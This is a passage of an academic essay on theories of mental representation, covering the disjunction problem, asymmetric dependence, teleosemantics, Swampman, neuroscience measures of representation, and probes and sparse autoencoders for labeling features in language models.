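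The reply is reasonable for voltmeters, but it helps less with the horse unit. If we disregard cows on dark nights, the probability of a horse given the firing rises to 90/120, or 0.75. To raise it to 1, we must disregard every scene in which the unit fires without a horse present. We could justify that only by treating those firings as errors, but the theory was supposed to explain which firings are errors.

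The requirement of a lawful connection is more useful. If it is only a coincidence that one telephone rings whenever another does, Dretske denies that the first carries information about the second. This requirement excludes the boats in the harbour, whose numbers happened to fit a formula on three mornings. But each signal still carries a lot of information. Any signal that carries the information that something is a square also carries the information that it is a rectangle, that it is not a circle, and that it is a circle or a square.

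Information in this sense can't be false either. Dretske compares false information to a decoy duck, which is not a kind of duck. He uses learning to explain how beliefs can be false. A teacher shows a child birds and other things, and corrects her until a structure in her head responds to the information that a thing is a bird. If she later sees an aeroplane and says "bird", the same structure has occurred without the information it developed to carry, and she has a false belief.

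Fodor called this "ingenious but hopeless". He objected that learning has no definite end and that the proposal doesn't cover innate representations. His main objection was that if an aeroplane sets off the structure the day after training ends, one would presumably have done so the day before, had it flown past. Training therefore established a correlation with *bird or aeroplane*, so the child has not misrepresented the aeroplane.

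Dretske can hardly refuse to consider what would have happened, because he relies on the same sort of test himself. All the water that a child learns from contains oxygen, but he says her concept of water isn't a concept of oxygen because she wouldn't apply it to rust or air. He could add that the teacher would have corrected her about the aeroplane. But then, as Fodor points out, what her concept represents depends on the teacher's intentions, and the theory was meant to explain intentions along with other thoughts.

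### Does covariance explain abstraction?

Robert Cummins thinks that causal theories, despite these troubles, explain better than resemblance how a state could represent cats in general, an important question he raises in *Mental Representation and Meaning*. George Berkeley had observed that nobody can form an image that fits every triangle equally well. Physical vehicles are even less suited than images to representing a whole category, because an image can leave a detail blank but a physical thing must have a definite size and shape. No object is both equally similar to all cats and more similar to every cat than to anything else.

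Cummins illustrates the correlational alternative to resemblance with an imaginary machine called LOCKE, after John Locke. A television camera feeds a device that punches a card for whatever is in view. A sorter compares this card with a stack of master cards, and when it finds a master card whose holes all appear in the new card, the machine displays the word on the back of the master card. A pattern of holes represents cats if it appears on new cards when, only when and because the camera faces a cat. The card needn't look like a cat, and one pattern can represent cats of every colour and size.

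Another of Cummins's examples suggests a reason to doubt that covariance explains abstraction. He describes a machine that identifies colours by matching objects against plastic chips. A round blue chip stands for blue only because the machine ignores shape. If the machine ignored colour instead, the same chip would stand for round. If ignoring other properties achieves abstraction, a resemblance theorist can appeal to it too, and say that the chip represents the property the machine compares. Cummins replies that the chip's own colour then becomes inessential, since any chip would do if blue things, and only blue things, brought it up. He is right that likeness is unnecessary, but that doesn't show that covariance explains abstraction.

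Covariance also has to pick out the right class. The horse unit misses ten horses in a hundred and fires at ninety other things. Its firing covaries with a class that is general enough but isn't the class of horses. Cummins notes in *Covariance II* that if some cats never set off a state, the state seems to represent only the cats that do.

A causal theorist can answer that the state *would* occur with all cats and only cats if conditions were ideal. Cummins objects that good light and a healthy eye are not enough, because perception also relies on stored knowledge. His evidence includes the Ames room, where people whose eyes and brains are working properly misjudge heights because vision relies on the assumption that corners are square, and the room's corners are not. Ideal conditions would therefore have to include the right stored assumptions, which are themselves representations, so defining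 representation by ideal conditions is circular.

Fodor answers, in a passage Cummins quotes in *Covariance II*, that only the correlation matters, not how the brain achieves it. We can point to the mechanism that links cats to the state without mentioning any representations inside it. Cummins compares this to defining caloric, the fluid once supposed to make things hot, as whatever increases in a pan of water on a lighted stove, which identifies caloric without explaining it. The comparison is a little unfair, since nobody doubts that the mechanism exists. But Cummins is right that pointing to a mechanism doesn't show which of the things it responds to is its proper object.

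### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

In 1987 Fodor proposed a solution that needs neither a teacher nor ideal conditions. The mistakes depend on the correct cases, he argued, and the correct cases do not depend on the mistakes. Cows on dark nights set off the horse unit only because they look like horses and horses set it off. If we learned to recognise cows in the dark, horses would still set it off. Following the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, we can say that the unit means *horse* if:

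1. it is a law that horses make it fire;
2. anything else that makes it fire does so only because horses do, and horses do not make it fire because the other thing does;
3. this dependence holds at a single time, so that if the law about horses broke down, the others would break down at that moment.

The third condition deals with cases like Pavlov's dogs. A bell makes a dog salivate only because food did so earlier, yet salivation doesn't mean food. Fodor excludes such cases because the dependence in them lies in the history of training.

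The theory gives the intended answer about disjunctions. If horses stopped setting off the unit, the law that *horse or dark-night cow* sets it off would fail too. But that law could fail while horses still set off the unit.

Several counterexamples are standard. An electrode in the right place would make the unit fire whether or not horses did. Almost any neuron will fire if we stimulate it, so the second condition would hardly ever hold. Another counterexample concerns jade, which is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, that people once couldn't tell apart. Suppose a state responds to both. If either mineral stopped triggering it, the other would too. Neither depends on the other in the required one-way manner, so the state can't mean *jadeite* or *nephrite*. It can't mean *jade* either, because the law about jade would fail if the law about either mineral did.

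In *Covariance II*, Cummins questions whether mistakes depend on correct cases at all. His example uses mice and shrews, but horses and cows will do. Horses produce a horsey look, and the horsey look makes the unit fire. If the look no longer made the unit fire, neither animal would set it off. If a disfiguring disease changed how horses look, horses would no longer set it off, but cows seen on a dark night still would. To get Fodor's result, we have to assume that the link between the look and the unit fails when we ask what would happen without the law about horses, but holds when we ask what would happen without the law about cows. Cummins admits that this is no refutation, since a theorist may lay down rules for such questions, but he finds it hard to believe that the unit means *horse* because of anything so contrived.

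Fodor's account may also be circular. A neuron's firing is an electrical and chemical event, and it would be surprising if cows could cause such an event only because horses can. The natural explanation for this dependence is that the firing means *horse* and we mistake the cow for a horse. But that explanation assumes the meaning that Fodor needs the dependence to explain.

### Horse, retinal image or light?

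The rival contents considered so far have been separate objects in the world, such as a horse and a cow. Rival contents can also lie along a single causal chain that ends at the unit, as do the horse, the light it reflects and the image on the retina.

Asymmetric dependence seems to imply that the unit means the retinal image rather than the horse. Suppose that horses affect the unit through only one kind of retinal image. If that image no longer set off the unit, horses wouldn't either. If horses looked different, they would no longer set off the unit, but the image still would. The law about horses therefore depends on the law about the image and not the other way round, so by Fodor's own conditions the unit means the image. In reality, horses produce many images, as well as sounds. No single image is then fundamental, since the others could sustain the law about horses. But the law about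 horses isn't fundamental either, and the theory threatens to give the unit no content. Fodor offered two reasons for thinking that his theory picks out the object in the environment, and Adams and Aizawa (1997) challenged his reasoning in *Fodor's Asymmetric Causal Dependency Theory and Proximal Projections*.

The rule of best correlation has the same difficulty. By the data-processing inequality, the unit's firing carries at least as much information about the retinal image as about the horse, because the horse affects the firing only through that image. Remote causes, such as the farmer who opened the gate or the horse's great-grandmother, generally correlate with the firing less well than the horse does, so the rule excludes them. But it doesn't exclude causes closer to the unit than the horse, and the firing may correlate best with a neighbouring cell. Specifying normal viewing conditions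 doesn't help, because light and the retina still come between the horse and the unit.

Dretske's partial answer is that the images that lead someone to recognise a horse vary endlessly in size, shape and brightness, and often have nothing in common except the information they carry. The horse is the simplest thing that unites them. However, the disjunction "one of these images" unites them too. To prefer the horse, a theorist has to say that a long list of images isn't the sort of thing a state can be about. This again restricts the candidate contents rather than the causal relation.

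### Comparing the candidates

More recent theories don't require certainty, and they determine what a state represents by comparing candidates. Eliasmith holds that a neural state is about whichever of its causes has the highest statistical dependence with it under all stimulus conditions. He limits the candidates to causes mainly to exclude things, such as the flies, that correlate with the state through a common cause.

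A similar theory by Marius Usher, set out in *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content* (2001), has two conditions, which Artiga and Sebastián state as follows. A state *R* represents *S* if

P(*R* | *S*) > P(*R* | *S*′) for every other candidate *S*′, and
P(*S* | *R*) > P(*S* | *R*′) for every other state *R*′.

The first condition compares the objects a vehicle might represent, and the second compares the vehicles that might represent an object. Under the second condition, a unit that responds to mammals in general doesn't represent horses, even though it may respond to them, because the horse unit's firing is better evidence of a horse.

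These theories improve on the rule of best correlation because they allow for error. Suppose cows appear in 200 of the thousand scenes, 60 at night, when the unit always fires at them, and 140 by day, when it never does. The unit fires at 90% of horses but only 30% of cows, so *horse* scores higher than *cow* even though half of the firings are false alarms.

This result depends on which candidates are allowed, though. The unit fires at 100% of cows on dark nights, so if *cow on a dark night* is a candidate, it beats *horse*. Robert Rupert's theory avoids this by admitting only natural kinds, such as horses and cows. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one kind sets off a state in four meetings out of six, a second in three out of three and a third in one out of four. The state represents the second kind, although the first has set it off more often. Retinal images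 of horses presumably aren't a natural kind, so the restriction may also solve the distance problem. But the theory then depends almost entirely on its list of kinds, much as resemblance theories depended on natural properties. Saddles and kerbs aren't natural kinds, so thoughts about them will need a different theory. A small child may also think of pigs more reliably when somebody asks which animal goes "oink" than when she meets a pig. If questions count as a kind, her thought would be about the question.

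Artiga and Sebastián object that some creatures may be wrong more often than right. The dronefly is harmless but looks like a honeybee, so predators leave it alone. Suppose that a predator encounters 40 bees and 60 droneflies, and that its warning state occurs at 60% of each. Then 24 bees and 36 droneflies set off the state, so if it means *bee*, it is wrong more often than right. Usher's first condition fails because bees and droneflies set off the state at the same rate. If bees evolved to look slightly less like the insects that predators avoid, droneflies would set it off at a higher rate than bees. But if the state meant *dronefly*, the predator's avoidance would make no sense, since droneflies are good to eat.

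Artiga and Sebastián object more generally that such theories make content depend on how common things are, which would mean that killing some bees could change what a frog's state is about. This objection doesn't fully apply to Usher's first condition, since the proportion of bees that set off a state need not change when there are fewer bees. The example is still good evidence that a state's content can differ from its most effective cause.

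### What a causal link leaves open

Causal theories remove some of the triviality. The horse unit no longer represents things that merely vary with it, or the flies, or the exact double of a horse the unit has been exposed to. But on a bare causal theory, hoofprints and swarming flies still represent horses. Dretske accepts that there are traces of the mental in voltmeters and thermometers, and thinks minds differ from them in how they process information. Fodor instead says that the rings in a tree stump represent its age only for the people who count them.

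Artiga and Sebastián therefore say that informational theories don't explain why a state has any content at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that this is a separate problem, because any condition sufficient for having a particular content is also sufficient for having some content. That is true, but it helps only if the theory's conditions are sufficient. A causal link alone doesn't seem to be, since hooves cause hoofprints and hoofprints don't seem to represent hooves.

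Choosing between contents is even harder. Fodor mentions a coin in his pocket whose diameter changes slightly with temperature. The diameter varies with the temperature of either the air or his body when the other stays constant. There is no reason to say that the coin represents one of these temperatures and misrepresents it whenever the other interferes. A column of mercury in a glass tube can likewise respond to both temperature and atmospheric pressure, and the same tube could serve as a thermometer or a pressure gauge. The causes are the same in both uses, so a low reading on a warm day is a mistake about the temperature only because the tube is for measuring temperature.

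## Function and use as what singles out content

A glass tube of mercury is for measuring temperature because somebody made it for that. A theory of thought can't appeal to makers who already have thoughts, but living things have parts that are for something even though nobody designed them. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Both effects are useful, since doctors listen to the noise, but Martínez points out that the heart is only for pumping.

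Teleosemantics is the family of theories that make content depend on functions of this kind. Martínez describes it as by far the most popular research programme on mental representation. It answers the triviality objection by requiring that a correlation or structural correspondence count as representation only if the system uses it. For example, nothing in a tree uses the correlation between its rings and its age, so the rings represent nothing to the tree.

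### Functions and mistakes

Most of these theorists explain functions by history. A part's function is whatever earlier parts of the same type did that led natural selection to preserve the type. Learning can also supply functions, when an animal keeps a response because of its past results. A part can therefore have a function that it is unable to perform. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, internal damage stops Joe's pineal gland from secreting melatonin, but secreting melatonin is still its function. Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* attributes some failures to abnormal conditions during a thing's production, which can leave it unable to perform its function. A thing can also have a function that most things of its type never perform. The function of sperm is to fertilise eggs, for example, but most sperm never reach one.

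Suppose the horse unit belongs to a wild pony and that, whenever it fires, the pony walks towards whatever it has seen. The pony gains the protection of a herd if it joins a horse, but gains nothing if it joins a cow. Suppose also that the thousand scenes described earlier are typical of its ancestors' lives. In those scenes, their units fired at 90 horses and at 90 other things, 60 of them cows on dark nights. Natural selection kept the connection between firing and walking because of the walks that ended at horses, since the others brought no benefit. If the unit's content is the condition that explains past success, its content is *horse*, and firing at a cow is a mistake even though cows on dark nights set the unit off every time.

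It no longer matters that the unit correlates better with *horse or cow on a dark night*, because the cows account for none of the benefit. The flies don't matter either, although they were swarming at 81 of the 90 successful firings. The ancestors gained just as much from each of the nine horses without flies, and nothing from the nine firings with flies but no horse.

Function doesn't always single out one content. Dretske proposed in 1986 that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating, but he found that some marine bacteria pose a problem for this proposal. The bacteria avoid oxygen, and tiny magnets inside them line up with the earth's magnetic field and steer them down into sediment with little oxygen. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them upwards to their deaths. If the tiny magnets have the function of indicating where there is little oxygen, this is misrepresentation.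 If their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they represent it correctly, because the bar magnet has changed that field. Natural selection favoured magnets that indicated both, since the bacteria reached the sediment by following the field. Dretske answered that definite content requires an ability to learn new ways of detecting the same thing, but this requirement seems to rule out definite content in innate perception.

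### Producers and consumers

Ruth Millikan, whose 1984 book was the first full statement of teleosemantics, pays more attention to what happens after a state occurs. On her account, a representation is a message from a producer to a consumer, and natural selection or learning has fitted the two to each other. In one of her examples, a beaver slaps the water with its tail and other beavers dive for cover. We can work out the content of the slap in four steps.

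1. Identify the consumers and what their response is for. The consumers are the other beavers, and diving is for escaping danger.
2. Go back to the occasions on which the response helped ancestral consumers and so helped to preserve the arrangement.
3. Find the rule that paired signals with conditions in the world on those occasions and helps to explain the success. Diving helped when there was danger at the place and time of the splash.
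4. Apply the rule to the present signal. This splash means that there is danger here and now.

A beaver that slaps at a drifting log sends a false message, because the rule comes from past successes, not from whatever triggers the slap today. The rule doesn't have to hold most of the time. In the earlier case of the bees and droneflies, only the bees help explain why the predator's avoidance persisted, so the predator's warning state can be about bees even if it is wrong more often than right.

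Millikan's rules are structural correspondences. When honeybees find nectar, they perform a waggle dance, in which the length and direction of a waggling run vary with the distance and direction of the nectar. Suppose there are three lengths of run and three distances. By Newman's construction, each of the six ways to pair runs with distances is an isomorphism under some relation. But the bees that follow the dance fly a certain distance in response to each run, and only one pairing matches each run with the distance at which they find nectar. The other five do not explain how the bees get food, and neither does a match between the runs and three boats at various distances from a quay, although distance from a quay is a perfectly natural relation. Use therefore excludes ready-made matches that a restriction to natural relations allows.

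### Food, fly or small dark thing

A frog's visual system responds to small, dark, moving things, and the frog snaps at them. In a pond these are mostly flies, but in a laboratory the frog will also snap at a dark pellet flicked past it. Theorists have argued for decades about whether the frog makes a mistake when it snaps at the pellet.

Millikan's theory implies that the frog's visual state means that there is frog food here now. The state's consumer is the set of mechanisms that catches prey. Its function is to feed the frog, and it has done so when the state coincided with food. This also deals with the problem of distance along the causal chain, because reflected light and retinal images do not feed the frog.

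The frog's ancestors needed oxygen and gravity as well as food, but it would be odd if the state represented those. Defenders reply that the content includes only conditions specific to the state, and oxygen is there whether or not the frog sees anything. A harder case is that eating a fly did the ancestors no good if it carried a fatal infection or a crow was standing nearby. Karen Neander argued that Millikan's theory therefore makes the content something like *uninfected food with no crow about*. Millikan answers that the visual system could have the function of producing a state with that content only if something reaching the eye carried that information, and nothing does. This answer depends on a fairly strict notion of information. If a sight carries information about whatever it makes more probable, then the sight of a small, dark, moving thing does carry the information that there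 is uninfected food with no crow about.

David Papineau also starts from the results of behaviour. In *Teleosemantics*, he uses the example of vervet monkeys, which have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. They run up trees at the leopard call, look up at the eagle call and look down at the snake call, and each call is true when the response to it would help them survive. For creatures with beliefs and desires, he explains desires first. The content of a desire is the effect for which selection or learning favoured it, and the content of a belief is, roughly, the condition under which acting on it is guaranteed to satisfy the desire. If I want food and go to the fridge because of a belief, the belief is that there is food in the fridge.

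Nobody acts on one belief alone. I also have to be right about where the fridge is, so Papineau applies his rule to sets of beliefs and compares sets that share a member. But even if all my beliefs are true, I could still fail because of some background condition I have no belief about. The desire for food also has several effects that selection favoured, including bodily movements, eating, the uptake of nutrients and survival. Papineau picks out the most immediate effect at a certain level of analysis, but critics doubt that this leaves only one.

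Neander thinks content depends on what a sensory system has the function of responding to. Nutritional value has no effect on a frog's eye, so natural selection can't have favoured a visual system for responding to it. Selection favoured a response to small, dark, moving things because enough of them were nutritious. On this theory, a frog that snaps at a pellet has seen it correctly, even though it gets no food from it. Frogs can still make mistakes, since a frog with damage to its thalamus will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own limbs.

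Neander needs a separate clause to exclude the light and the retinal image from the content, because the frog's visual system responds to them too. She says natural selection favoured responding to the light as a means of responding to the object, and not the other way round. This resembles Fodor's asymmetric dependence, except that the dependence lies in the history of selection, where it may be possible to explain it. Some critics question whether the clause fits the rest of her theory.

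Paul Pietroski's kimu are a test case for the two approaches. These imaginary animals were colour-blind until a mutation gave some of them a brain state that red things cause. They enjoy being in the state, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to see the sunrise. The mutation spreads only because this keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. On Millikan's theory, the state means that there are no snorf nearby, and she accepts this. But if someone planted a red flag among a crowd of snorf, the kimu would eagerly join them. Neander's theory, on which the state means *red*, makes better sense of this behaviour, though Millikan's makes better sense of why there are kimu that climb hills.

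Other theorists have proposed further contents for the frog's representation. Nicholas Agar combines the visible properties with the nutritional one. Martínez has argued that the content is the natural kind that explains why those properties occur together, something like *fly*. The proposals differ on simple cases, such as a pellet and an edible beetle that are both small, dark and moving.

| Candidate content | Snapping at the pellet | Snapping at the beetle |
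|---|---|---|
| Frog food | Mistake | Correct |
| Fly | Mistake | Mistake |
| Something small, dark and moving | Correct | Correct |
| Small, dark, moving food | Mistake | Correct |

Fodor thought that an appeal to selection could not determine what the frog represents. If all the flies in the pond are small, dark and moving, and nothing else is, then a mechanism for snapping at flies is equally a mechanism for snapping at small, dark, moving things. Millikan and Neander can both reply that the two properties had different effects, since being a fly made the target nourishing, while being small, dark and moving made the frog's eye respond to it. But because both properties contributed to the mechanism's success, the history of selection doesn't determine which of them is the content. The choice depends on whether we are explaining how the frog finds its target or why snapping at it benefits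 the frog. Some philosophers, including Daniel Dennett, are willing to leave that choice open. The remaining indeterminacy is much smaller than the one the triviality objection began with, because the four candidates all concern the thing in front of the frog and no longer include the boats, the flies' ancestors or the light on the retina.

### Shea and the rat's map

Many brain areas connect with each other in both directions, which makes it hard to divide them into producers and consumers. Shea drops the requirement for such a division. He starts from task functions, his term for outcomes that a system produces robustly and that some process has stabilised. An outcome is robust if the system produces it in response to different inputs and in different conditions. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes doesn't meet this standard, but one that also closes them when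 the light changes just about does. Natural selection can stabilise an outcome, as can learning from feedback or the outcome's past contribution to the organism's own survival. An outcome can also be a task function because someone designed the system to produce it.

On Shea's account, a correlation or structural correspondence fixes content when it directly helps to explain how the system performs its task functions. In reply to critics, Shea argues that task functions and these relations naturally occur together, because processes that stabilise outcomes favour robust ones, and a good way to achieve outcomes robustly is to compute with inner states and rely on their relations to the world.

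The place cells in a rat's hippocampus illustrate the difference between a correspondence that is merely present and one that the animal exploits. Lee and Calder (2023), in *The many problems with S-representation (and how to solve them)*, report that the strengths of the connections between these cells correspond to the distances between the places at which they fire. Suppose a rat pauses at a junction where one route to food passes through one place and another passes through three. If activity starts in the cell for the junction and spreads along the strong connections, it reaches the cell for the food in two steps by the short route and four by the long one. A rat that takes the route along which activity arrives first will eat sooner, because the connections match the layout of the places. If a new wall blocks the short route before the connections have changed, the rat will have the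 layout wrong.

Suppose that the cells also differ in size, and that the larger cells happen to belong to places nearer the door. This correspondence is real, and nobody made it up to fit. But nothing in the rat responds to the size of the cells. Shuffling the sizes would leave the rat's route unchanged, whereas shuffling the connections would make it get lost. Because the rat doesn't use the match between size and distance, that match gives the cells no content. The pattern of connections will also match other things with the same layout, perhaps some moored boats, but that match doesn't help explain how the rat gets fed.

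There is good experimental evidence that rats use place cells. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, cite work in which experimenters stimulated place cells for locations that a rat associated with a reward or with the start of a task. The rat then behaved appropriately for those locations, though it was somewhere else. In another experiment, researchers gave a sleeping rat rewarding brain stimulation whenever a certain place cell fired, and on waking the rat headed for that cell's place. These results show that a cell's firing guides behaviour suited to a location, but not that the rat uses the relations among the cells. The better evidence for that is route planning, in which, as Lee and Calder describe it, the rat uses the map without being at the places concerned.

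Some of Shea's critics think that his conditions are still too permissive, and others think that the distinction he draws does not matter for explanation. His account may also assign contents that are too specific, as Millikan's does, because on his account too, infected food does not help to explain a frog's success.

### Does the state do the work of a representation?

A state can be useful without being useful as a representation. William Ramsey presses this point in *Demands on a representational theory* (2007), where he complains that in many places "representation" now means little more than an "inner" or "causally relevant" state. A purely mechanical account of a mental capacity would have to mention inner states that respond to inputs, and on one popular view those states would represent the inputs. A non-representational account of the mind would then be almost inconceivable. This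 form of triviality comes from the way scientists use the word "representation", not from the mathematics of likeness or correlation.

Ramsey therefore asks for a job description, an account of what a state does that makes it a representation. Morgan (2013), in *Representations gone mental*, illustrates this demand with the kidney. If a physiologist said that kidneys filter blood using representations, we would want to know what representations added to the explanation in terms of hormones and tubes. Ramsey thinks that detectors, which he calls receptors, do not meet this demand. The infrared sensor in an automatic tap turns on the water when hands are near, but it does the same job as the handle on an ordinary tap, and nobody thinks the handle represents hands.

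Ramsey thinks that adding a function doesn't save correlational theories from the triviality objection. Someone might plant a tree where its shadow will shade a bench in the afternoon. The planter uses the way the shadow depends on the sun to keep cool, not to learn where the sun is. Ramsey is more sympathetic to structural representations, because an inner model stands in for the thing it models. His example is a toy car with an S-shaped groove inside it. As the car moves forward, a rudder follows the groove and turns the wheels, which keeps the car on an S-shaped road.

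Morgan replies that the two kinds of state are not distinct. When the sun is at an angle θ above the horizon, a 5-metre tree casts a shadow 5/tan θ metres long on level ground, so the shadow lengthens from 5 metres to about 8.7 metres as the sun drops from 45 degrees to 30. We could use the shadow to detect where the sun is precisely because its lengths correspond in order to the sun's angles. Even a detector with only two states has a simple correspondence with what it detects, as the cricket's ear cell did. An oil light on a dashboard makes fewer distinctions than a fuel gauge, but Morgan thinks it is no less a measuring instrument.

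The conditions for use are also alike. The psychologist Randy Gallistel requires a structural representation to correspond to something in the world, to do so because of a causal link, and to guide behaviour towards that thing. Dretske requires a detector to respond to something and to have gained its control of behaviour because of that response. The internal clocks that keep plants as well as animals in step with day and night meet both sets of conditions. The clock of a Somalian cavefish, which evolved in darkness and runs on a 47-hour cycle, meets neither. Morgan concludes that receptors just are structural representations, and that neither notion captures what is special about minds.

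Lee and Calder would disagree, because they require more than that a state correspond to something and guide action. The system must also be able to use the state when the thing it corresponds to is absent, and be able to detect and correct a mismatch. The strip in a thermostat fails both of these further tests. Ramsey's toy car also fails them, as far as anyone can tell, and its failure supports Morgan's suspicion that people who contrast models with detectors have been thinking of memory and imagination. Lee and Calder offer their conditions as sufficient for representation and allow that there may be other ways to represent.

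Morgan is right that correspondence alone doesn't separate maps from detectors, but the animal uses something different in each case. A fruit fly avoids heat using neurons whose activity varies with temperature, and their current state is enough to steer it. The rat at the junction relies on how its cells are connected to one another. Shea therefore denies that exploiting a structural correspondence is just a case of exploiting a correlation. These are two ways of using a relation to the world, but it doesn't follow that only one of them is representation.

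Piccinini, in *Recent Progress on Explaining Intentionality*, holds that neuroscientists observe structural representations in the brain and don't just postulate them. Angela Mendelovici replies that an account of representation in the brain sciences may not explain the aboutness we notice when we think that 2 + 2 = 4 or see a blue cup. Her point is fair, but it applies to every theory in this debate, so it is no reason to prefer one to another.

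### A duplicate without a history

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that a chance collision of particles produced an exact physical duplicate of him. This Swampman has no ancestors and has learned nothing. If functions come from history, none of his parts has a function, and standard teleosemantic theories imply that he has no beliefs, desires or perceptions. Yet he would talk as Davidson does, and horses would affect his brain as they affect Davidson's. Many people find it incredible that he would not be thinking about anything.

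Millikan and Neander say that Swampman's mental states have no content, and that our intuition that they do is mistaken. In nature, anything as intricate as an eye has a history of selection, so we wrongly assume that Swampman has one too. They compare their theory to the claim that water is H₂O. People in 1700 could imagine water without hydrogen, but they were not imagining a real possibility. One might object that the hidden nature of water explains how water behaves, while Swampman's lack of a history makes no difference to what he does next. They answer that biology has other historical categories, such as species and offspring, and that an exact copy of someone's daughter that formed by chance would not be their daughter.

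Papineau, by contrast, allows that Swampman might have thoughts, and says that teleosemantics is a claim about what thoughts are in the actual world. The drawback is that the theory then no longer seems to explain what thinking consists in.

One can also change the account of function. Bence Nanay holds that a trait has the function of doing something if doing it *would* contribute to the organism's fitness, a condition Swampman's traits can meet immediately. Piccinini ties functions to regular contributions to goals such as survival. Shea still requires some history, but very little, because learning and an individual's own survival can stabilise outcomes. On his account, Swampman would have no contents at first and would start to acquire them as his behaviour began to succeed, which seems tolerable. Swampman is a problem for one account of what counts as success, and the idea that content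 depends on successful use does not require that account.

### Content as a gloss

The facts about selection left four candidate contents for the frog's state, so perhaps we choose among them. Egan, in her precis of *Deflating Mental Representation*, says something close to this about all mental content. She denies that any special relation holds between a mental state and what it is about. On her view, the same kind of state could have had a different content or none, and people attribute contents for practical reasons. The publisher's description of *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025) adds that the states are real causes of behaviour, and calls the content a "pragmatically motivated gloss". Orlandi (2026), in a review of the book, presents Egan's view as an alternative both to realism and to the view that representations are useful fictions.

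Pragmatism about content fits the frog example well. A vision scientist can say that the frog's state represents something small and dark, and an ecologist can say that it represents food, without necessarily disagreeing. *Decoding cognitive neuroscience* objects to pragmatism as a general view and defends the explanatory role of content. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, are uneasy about combining realism about vehicles with pragmatism about their contents. One reason to share their unease is that neuroscientists often decide which patterns of firing count as one vehicle by asking what the patterns carry information about.

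Morgan makes a related objection to Ramsey, who suggests that what a scientist wants to explain settles what an inner model is a model of. Morgan objects that rats' maps were maps of something before any scientist studied them. Egan can reply that the rats' cells were already doing all their work by then, and that only the description came later. But what the cells do for the rat limits which descriptions are useful. No scientist's purpose would make it helpful to say that place cells represent moored boats. Egan's view is most convincing about the last few candidate contents, which the facts about use leave open, and least convincing about the enormous number that those facts exclude.

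### Four measures in neuroscience

Neuroscientists have had to decide what counts as evidence for representation even though philosophers disagree. Pohl and colleagues sort that evidence into four dimensions, three of which are statistical. Let *s* be the feature that a neural response *r* may represent, *n* some other feature, and *H* uncertainty in bits.

- Sensitivity is I(*s*; *r*)/H(*s*), the share of the uncertainty about the feature that the response removes.
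- Specificity is I(*s*; *r*)/H(*r*), the share of the variation in the response that the feature explains.
- Invariance is 1 − I(*n*; *r* | *s*)/H(*r* | *s*). It equals 1 if, once we know the feature *s*, the other feature tells us nothing more about the response.

The fourth is functionality, which means later processes in the brain use the response as information about the feature. Since use is causal, the best evidence comes from interfering with the response and seeing what changes.

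The horse unit's invariance to flies is exactly 1, because flies and firing are related only through horses. Its invariance to cows on dark nights is about 0.5. So the three statistical measures separate the flies from the horses, which simple correlation didn't, but they don't solve the disjunction problem.

| Feature | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| Horse or cow on a dark night | 0.69 | 0.65 |

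The disjunction does better on both counts. A test of functionality would not reverse this by itself, since stimulating the unit would make the pony walk whichever content we assigned to the unit. To count responses to cows as mistakes, we also need to know which walks helped the pony's ancestors. Pohl and colleagues offer the framework only as a way to organise the evidence for representation, not as a theory of what representation is.

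One of their own examples is numerosity, the number of things in a collection, which many researchers believe the parietal cortex represents. The evidence for functionality is strong. Magnetic stimulation of parietal areas impairs people's handling of number, and monkeys stopped responding to number when experimenters used a drug to silence their number-sensitive neurons. The firing of parietal neurons in monkeys also depends on how many items the monkeys see, which is evidence of sensitivity.

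The disagreement is about whether responses to number are invariant to other features. Some responses stay the same when the items look different, when numerals replace dots, and when sounds replace sights. But in one brain-imaging study, the number an area responded to most depended on the size of the items, and in another, activity in overlapping areas depended on both number and the numerals' printed size. The content may therefore be a mixture of number and size. Pohl and colleagues suggest that both sets of findings could be right if the neurons carry information about number and size together, and later processes extract number alone only when a task requires it.

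## Labels for network features drawn from correlations

Unlike neuroscientists, researchers who study artificial neural networks can record every unit on every input and repeat the experiment as often as they like. But as with the parietal neurons, they still have to ask whether activity that varies with a condition represents that condition.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a series of layers. After each layer, the activity for a token is a list of *d* numbers, where *d* is often in the thousands. These numbers are the coordinates of a point in a space of *d* dimensions. A feature may be a single unit, which is one number in the list, or a direction in the space, which is a weighted combination of many units. When researchers label a feature "horse", for example, the feature is a candidate vehicle and the label looks like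 a claim about its content. But the usual methods of choosing and checking labels measure only correlation.

### How a feature gets its label

With a probe, the researcher starts from a label and looks for a feature to fit it. She collects the network's activity *h* on examples that people have already sorted into horses and other things, and trains a small classifier to reproduce the sorting. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes

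*w* · *h* + *b* = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + ... + *w*_d*h*_d + *b*

and answers "horse" when the total is positive. Training adjusts the weights *w* and the constant *b* until the answers match the examples as well as possible. For a choice among several answers, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, write the linear probe as

*y* ~ softmax(*Ah* + *b*),

where *A* has one row of weights for each answer and the softmax function turns the totals into probabilities. The weights for "horse" pick out a direction in the space of activity, which can then carry the label.

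A researcher can also start from a feature and look for a label. She runs a large collection of texts or pictures through the network and examines the ones that make the feature most active. If they all involve horses, she labels the feature "horse". This often fails with single units, because many of them respond to several unrelated things. A popular explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network uses more directions than it has units, so each unit contributes to many of them.

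Researchers use sparse autoencoders to separate these directions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the standard design. For an activity vector *x*, the autoencoder computes

*z* = *f*(*W*_enc *x* + *b*_enc)
*x̂* = *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + ... + *z*_m*d*_m + *b*_dec.

The list *z* is much longer than *x*, often 16 to 64 times as long, but the function *f* sets most of its entries to zero. Each *d*_j is a direction that the autoencoder has learned, and *z*_j is how active that feature is on this input. Training minimises the average of

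‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁.

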